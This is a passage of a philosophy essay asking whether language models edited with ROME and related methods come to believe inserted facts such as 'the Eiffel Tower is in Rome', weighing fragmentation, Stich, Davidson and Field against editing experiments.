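| Mentions the famous tower in Paris and asks what it is called | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
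| Asks for the city of the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |

The first two rows describe answers the edited model gave in the LessWrong tests. The third is a prediction based on where ROME changes the model. The table can also include degrees of belief. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a person a separate set of credences for each kind of choice she faces. A model could then have a high credence in Rome in one row and a high credence in Paris in another, while the credences within each row are coherent.

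### Does fragmentation explain anything?

This defence would be worthless if one could make it fit any answers an edited model gave by adding rows to the table. Elga and Rayo say that if the situations are too specific, an access table becomes a mere list of how someone would respond, so the rows have to be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description.

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks the whole approach fails for a related reason. On the fragmentation view, people act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" only means that the belief is guiding what they do, this amounts to saying that they act on a belief when they act on it. The theory therefore needs an independent account of when each fragment becomes active. Norby argues that if psychologists discovered such an account, it would predict people's behaviour by itself, and fragments would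 add nothing.

For ROME, the similarity between a prompt's key and the edited key provides an independent account. An experimenter can compute this similarity before asking the question, much as Baser and colleagues did. On this defence, the model should answer "Rome" when given the tower's name, and often "Paris" when given a description of it. The prediction would be wrong if the model reliably answered "Rome" to descriptions whose keys were very different from the edited one, and "Paris" to the name.

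Norby could reply that the keys alone now explain the model's answers. From the similarity between keys, we can tell whether an answer is likely to change, but not what the new answer will be. If the model believes the tower is in Rome, we should be able to predict its new answers to many questions. When a prompt names the tower, the model should place it in Italy, expect its staff to speak Italian, and give the mayor of Rome as the mayor of its city. If it does, one belief explains many answers, so it is useful to attribute that belief to the model. If the model gives Rome as the city but France as the country and Italian as the local language, a defender of fragmentation needs a new row for nearly every question.

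Edited models failed most RippleEdits questions that named the edited subject and combined the new fact with another one, even though the subject's name gave them the right cue. Unedited models also miss some inferences of this kind, but the fragment that contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" still seems to include few other facts.

In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz objects more generally that the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why people can often put together two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. He thinks the real problem is retrieving information in the form a task requires from a store that holds it in many forms. This fits edited models well, since writing out intermediate steps helped GPT-J use edited facts without giving it any new information.

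Norby also objects that fragmentation makes belief too easy to have. If someone says to you, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat", you may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, although you know the tooth isn't gold. You then act as if it were gold in some circumstances, and if that were enough for belief, you would believe it. An edited model that answers "Rome" to direct questions but drops the claim when told to think critically looks more like someone going along with a claim than someone who believes it. To count as a belief, the new state would have to guide the model's answers in more situations, including some in which the model has been told to check its assumptions.

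A person with contradictory beliefs, such as Lewis, might notice the conflict once both came to mind and correct one of them. The edited model produced "the famous tower in Paris" and "Rome" in the same passage without any sign of noticing. This difference matters less than it seems to, because GPT-2 often contradicts itself without any editing. A more capable model might notice the conflict, but its weights normally stay fixed between conversations, so it would start the next one with the same two beliefs.

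### A model of many speakers, or a store of text

Hase and colleagues raise another possible explanation of these answers. The model may only simulate the people whose writing it learned from. In that case, in Jacob Andreas's words, which they quote, "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". An edit has no context, so it isn't clear whose beliefs it changes. Answers might then fail to change because a different prompt leads the model to imitate someone else.

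If this explains the failures, the model's answer should depend on who seems to be speaking. The answer might be "Rome" in the voice of a guidebook and "Paris" in the voice of a French schoolteacher. In the cases described so far, however, the answer depends on whether the prompt names the tower, and a single author could easily have written both kinds of prompt. ROME also averages the key for the tower's name over 50 pieces of text, which should make the edit less sensitive to the voice. A direct test would vary the voice while keeping the question the same, then vary the wording of the question while keeping the voice the same, and compare how much the answers change.

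The simulator view could still be true of models in general. Perhaps every character the model imitates draws on the same information about the tower, and the edit changes that information for all of them. We could then ask whether each character believes the tower is in Rome, and the same tests would apply.

The other explanation is that a language model is like a database. If one entry lists the tower in Rome and another lists it in Paris, the database's maintainers have made a mistake, but the database has not contradicted itself in the way a person would. On this view, we can explain an edited model's inconsistent answers without attributing any beliefs to it, fragmented or otherwise.

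The database view doesn't predict which answers will change after an edit, because a database's entries can be consistent or inconsistent. It mainly removes the expectation that the entries should agree. Training for truthfulness makes this view harder to defend for chatbots, but nobody knows how far it turns a store of text into something that aims at truth. So when a chatbot fails to draw a consequence after an edit, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be poor at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may still be reproducing its original training text.

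Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating some of these causes by training a model on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. If the text contained no contradictions, any contradiction in the model would be a failure of its own. They report that in the artificial world, the model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of inconsistency in its training text, and they take this as a sign that the model was responding to norms of rationality. But a database that faithfully copied its sources would show the same pattern, so the result doesn't favour one view over the other.

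### Nothing taught the model to revise its beliefs

Hase and colleagues see a further problem, even if a model does have beliefs and truth is their standard. If a model can hold coherent beliefs, there should be some setting of its weights at which it believes that the tower is in Rome and has adjusted everything else to match. But there is no reason to expect that a small change to the weights that makes "Rome" a more likely answer will produce that setting. The model first learned to predict a fixed body of text, and later to satisfy a fixed set of human judgements. Neither process required it to revise its other beliefs in response to a new fact, so a few more steps of similar training are unlikely to prompt it to do so.

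There is some evidence against this. Hase and colleagues cite Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that during further training, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved useful for predicting later data than on noisy ones. Giving more weight to better evidence is part of what a rational believer does. However, the finding concerns training on many examples, whereas a ROME edit gives the model no source to assess and calculates the change to the weight matrix directly from a formula.

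Models can also revise their answers in response to what they read. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model may update its beliefs temporarily within a conversation. LLaMA drew more consequences from a new fact in its prompt than from the same kind of fact introduced by a ROME edit. So a model may have some ability to revise its beliefs in response to text in its prompt, but not in response to changes to its weights.

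The lack of an update mechanism would explain why so little follows from an edit, but it doesn't show that the edited model has no new belief. Tom's surgeon also bypassed Tom's ability to learn from evidence, but Dennett's objection was that the surgeon had put in one sentence without any of the beliefs that would normally go with it. An edit would meet that objection if it supplied those other beliefs, or if the model then inferred them.

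## Could the edited state have no definite content?

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1983) describes Mrs T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her when she was young, and in her sixties she would still explain how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. In the last weeks of her life, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination is. She also couldn't say whether she herself had died, because she no longer remembered what dying was.

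Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated. Nearly all said no, and he agrees. The case is a problem for the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain with the right causal powers. If she had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever, her sentence about McKinley would have kept those powers, since it would have combined with her other memories in the usual way if she had got them back. The theory would then imply that she still had the belief.

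An edited model might likewise store "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" in some form without the sentence expressing anything. But Mrs T no longer understood her one remaining sentence because she had lost almost all related beliefs, including what death and assassination are. After a single edit, a model can still say what a tower is, which country Rome is in and who built the Eiffel Tower. It keeps plenty of information related to the edited claim, some of which contradicts it.

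Another of Stich's examples is closer to an edit. Paul, an ordinary man of our time, acquires a single sentence from the science of the distant future, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers", and may even say it aloud. The rest of his mind is in good order, but he doesn't share the future scientists' belief because he has none of the theory around it. So someone can be coherent about nearly everything and still have one sentence that expresses no belief. The edited model is a better candidate for belief than Paul, though, because it already uses "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" competently in many other sentences.

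### Belief by degrees

Stich thinks the question of what Mrs T believed has no clear answer for the earlier stages of her illness, but does have one for the end. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he argues that there was no single point at which she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. Her state gradually became less like the belief that you or I would express by saying "McKinley was assassinated". On his account, saying that someone believes something means that her state is similar enough to ours. The similarity can be in what the state leads her to think and do, in her related beliefs, or in what her words refer to.

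How much each of these counts depends on why we are asking. Stich imagines that Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. She can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, or a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. It is hard not to say she does this because she believes McKinley was assassinated, although she understands no more about assassination than before.

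By this standard, a travel agent who wants to know where an edited model will send her customers could fairly say that it believes the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A historian who asks it about the 1889 exhibition would be more reluctant to say so, though the two might agree about every answer the model gives. So it can be unclear whether the model has the belief just because "believe" is a loose word, even if nothing is wrong with the model. The no-content reading requires a stronger claim, that no description of the model's beliefs and meanings explains its answers better than all the others.

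### How much coherence does content need?

Donald Davidson's *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) offers an argument for that stronger claim. Davidson discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, though the cat went up a maple. We would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But if the oak is also the oldest tree nearby, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree nearby. Even to believe that something is a tree, the dog would seem to need many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn. Davidson doesn't think there is a fixed list of these, but without a good number of them, we would have no reason to say the dog's belief is about a tree.

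He concludes that a belief's identity depends on its place among other beliefs. If its logical connections changed enough, it would be a different belief. So nobody could have radically incoherent beliefs, because states that had lost their connections would no longer be beliefs.

It is hard to say how much incoherence is too much. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson says that nothing settles in advance which kinds and degrees of irrationality we can understand. The more irrational a person is, the harder it is to describe any of their attitudes, including the sensible ones.

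In *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, O'Brien (2006) argues that Davidson demands too much consistency. O'Brien imagines a community whose moral code leads people to believe whatever anyone tells them. They end up with contradictory beliefs on many subjects, but we can still understand them because we know their situation and their code. We also know a good deal about an edited model's situation, including which matrix the engineer rewrote. The comparison is imperfect because the code gives these people a motive for believing what they hear, whereas an edit gives the model no motive. But it suggests that widespread contradictions needn't make someone unintelligible if we can explain how they arose.

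A single edit usually produces far less incoherence than that. When Hase and colleagues edited their model's answers about one person, its answers about other people hardly changed. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still matches our answers about most of geography and most facts about the tower. On Davidson's argument, this agreement makes its claim one about the Eiffel Tower and Rome. His argument therefore counts against the no-content reading of an ordinary edit, if the model had beliefs to begin with.

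### Contradictory, divided or empty

When a model gives conflicting answers, it may have two definite beliefs that contradict each other. Alternatively, one of its words may refer partly to each of two things, or its answers may have no definite content.

Davidson's *Deception and Division* describes a man who deceives himself about his hair. He believes that he is bald and also believes that he isn't, and neither belief cancels the other. Davidson thinks nobody can believe an obvious contradiction, so the man doesn't have a single belief that he is both bald and not bald. He has two beliefs and fails to put them together. A model that outputs "Rome" when a prompt contains the tower's name and "Paris" when a prompt contains a description of it could be in the same condition, and fragmentation is one account of how this might happen. Both beliefs would have definite content, because they could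 contradict each other only if both were about the same tower.

A word can instead have divided reference. Hartry Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. The theory of relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, which stays the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Newton's followers held that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true only of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity and that we should see it as partially referring to both. On his account, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

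Suppose an edited model describes Gustave Eiffel's iron tower whenever the conversation is about history. When the conversation is about travel, it consistently describes a concrete tower beside the Tiber that opened in 1990. If "the Eiffel Tower" partially refers to both, we get these results:

| Sentence | If the name means the iron tower | If the name means the Roman tower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
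| The Eiffel Tower is in Europe | True | True | True |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo | False | False | False |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | False | True | Neither |

The name would still have a good deal of content, since many sentences containing it would be true or false. But saying "Rome" in some contexts and "Paris" in others isn't enough to divide the name's reference between two towers. The model's other answers would also have to describe two different towers, and the usual edit doesn't introduce a second one. The edit that made "saffron" behave like "cube" is a better candidate for divided reference. If the model said that a saffron has six faces but also that people cook with it, the word might partially refer to both the spice and the shape.

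Even then, using a name in a way that fits a second thing doesn't always divide the name's reference between the two. *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (Al-Khalfa, 2025) adapts an example from Kripke. A woman who knows a butcher called Jones sees another man, Smith, raking leaves in the distance. She takes him for Jones and thinks "Jones is raking leaves". Her thought fits Smith, but "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the thought is false if the butcher is asleep.

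Al-Khalfa uses the case to argue against the theory that a name refers to whatever makes the speaker's sentences express the most knowledge. In a simple version, the woman accepts eight sentences. Four of them express something she knows if "Jones" means the butcher, but six do if it means Smith, so the theory wrongly implies that it means Smith. Counting how many of a model's answers fit each tower could go wrong in the same way. The source of the name also matters, and the model learned it from text about the tower in Paris.

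If the edited state had no content, neither assuming one tower nor assuming two would help us predict what the model said next. The contradictory answers described so far are more orderly than that. Someone could learn when the model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity would use that law, or when a model would label a photograph of one actor with another actor's name.

### When an edit breaks the model

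A severe brain injury can leave someone making sounds that express no thought, and some edits have had a similar effect. Researchers found that a single ROME edit could make a GPT model lose its ability to do other tasks, lose earlier edits and repeat one word endlessly. To find the cause, *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) measured how varied the output of edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL models was and how much each edit had changed the weights. The edits fell into two groups, one with much larger weight changes than the other.

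The cause was a mistake in the original ROME code. In the formula Meng and colleagues published, k* is an average of the keys that the model produces after different pieces of text. The code used k* in some places and k₀, the key for the prompt alone, in others:

W' = W + (v* − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk₀)

If the same key is used throughout, the denominator is positive unless the key is zero. With two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the change to W very large. For a two-dimensional example, let C be the identity matrix, k* be (1, 0) and k₀ be (0.01, 1). The denominator is then 0.01, so each key receives the correction multiplied by 100 times the key's first component. For k₀ this multiple is 1, so the edited prompt still retrieves the new value, but a prompt with key (0.9, 0.1) receives 90 times the correction. Real keys for the same name are usually much more alike,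 so most edits don't cause this harm.

Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses k* throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. The model also no longer collapsed suddenly, and it could still do other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. But its score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when the researchers restored the original model after each edit. They acknowledge that r-ROME still damages a model gradually.

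So the endless repetition isn't evidence about what inserting a false fact does to a model, since the same mistake could have ruined the model after an edit that inserted a true one. The mistake may also explain some of the damage that older studies found after long series of ROME edits.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found subtler damage. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, one for each position up to four steps away in either direction. They trained a small two-layer model on random walks around these rings, in which each entity is followed by a relation and then by the entity it leads to. The model's internal states for the entities also came to form rings. Large language models have similar structures. In Llama 3.1, for example, the states for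 the days of the week form a loop.

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change facts about which entity was next to which. The edits also moved the states of other entities, sometimes so much that the ring disappeared. The distortion was greater when the new answer was further round the ring from the old one. The edited model became worse at recalling other facts and at inferring facts it had never seen. The researchers found similar distortion when they edited facts about the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models.

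This is better evidence for the no-content reading than endless repetition is, because the model still gives answers. "Wednesday" seems to mean what it does largely because of its place between Tuesday and Thursday. If an edit thoroughly scrambled the order of the days in a model, it would be hard to say which day "Wednesday" stood for. The Eiffel Tower is less closely tied to other things, since moving it to Rome wouldn't change the location of any other tower, while moving Wednesday to the weekend would disturb the other days. The small model also learned only its rings, so an edit might do less damage in a model that has learned more about each entity.

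Inserting supporting beliefs along with a new belief, as Dennett suggests a surgeon should, can cause another kind of interference. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, collected 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects and tested six editing methods on three models. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a later edit about a subject tended to undo an earlier one, because both used almost the same key. An engineer who edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then inserted the date of the move might therefore lose the new location. However, in a test with MEMIT on GPT-J, putting more of the edits on the same subjects did no extra harm to the model's general performance.

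These results suggest a rough scale, from an edit that leaves content intact to one that destroys it.

| What happened | What the model can still do | Does its state have definite content? |
|---|---|---|
| One successful edit about a tower | Give the new answer and most of its old ones | Yes, if it had any before |
| Several edits about one subject | Answer most questions, but often without the earlier edits | Yes, though not always the intended content |
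| 5,000 edits with r-ROME | Give the new answers and do other language tasks, with many errors about neighbouring facts | Mostly, but less clearly where errors are common |
| An edit that scrambles an ordered set, such as the days | Produce sentences about the set, with worse recall and inference | Doubtful for names in that set |
| An edit that makes it repeat one word | Almost nothing | No |

### Can the model repair a contradiction?

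Human beliefs are patchy too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no content. Davidson once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, which was a mirror image of his own. He thought that the neighbour's wife was visiting, that it was exceptionally kind of her to offer him a drink, and that his own wife had rearranged the furniture and bought some more. He was badly wrong, and slow to apply his own standards of evidence, but he definitely believed that he was in his own house.

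*A Philosophy of Model Editing*, from ICLR Blogposts, contrasts human beliefs, which can be modular and inconsistent, with neural networks, which are more globally connected. If that were right, inconsistency might be stronger evidence against definite content in a model than in a person. But edited models often fail to carry a new fact over to related ones, so they seem modular and inconsistent too. An edit can also disturb the model's information about neighbouring facts without correcting it.

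A better reply is that people tend to repair a contradiction when someone shows it to them. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms of Frege's logic led to a contradiction. Frege recognised the problem at once and tried to change the axioms. Davidson similarly suggests that someone who accepts a principle of reasoning may sometimes break it, but should be more likely to follow it when given more time to think or helped by a teacher's questions. Some people refuse to repair a contradiction, as Davidson's father sometimes did when someone accused him of contradicting himself.

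The evidence on edited models is indirect. The edited GPT-2 that placed "the famous tower in Paris" in Rome gave no sign of the conflict, but nobody pointed it out. When Slocum and colleagues told a model edited with AlphaEdit that it had learned something false, it again gave the true result of the Kansas vote. This looks like a repair in favour of the old belief. But the words before a subject's name affect its key, so the warning may just have stopped the edit from taking effect.

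Models trained on documents more often defended the new claim. The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe its prompt invented a rebranding of Apple's headquarters to explain why the company's website contradicted the prompt. This is much like Davidson supposing that his wife had bought new furniture.

Such explanations count somewhat against the no-content reading, because they treat the new claim and the contrary evidence as about the same thing. They are weak evidence, though, since a language model can invent an explanation for almost anything. A more direct test would show an edited model its own two contradictory answers about the tower and ask which is right. The experimenter would repeat this in fresh conversations, swap the order of the answers, and check whether the model changed its other answers to fit its choice. If the choice depended only on the order, the model wouldn't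 be repairing the contradiction. The experimenter should also give an unedited copy similar contradictions, to find out whether the model could repair them before the edit.
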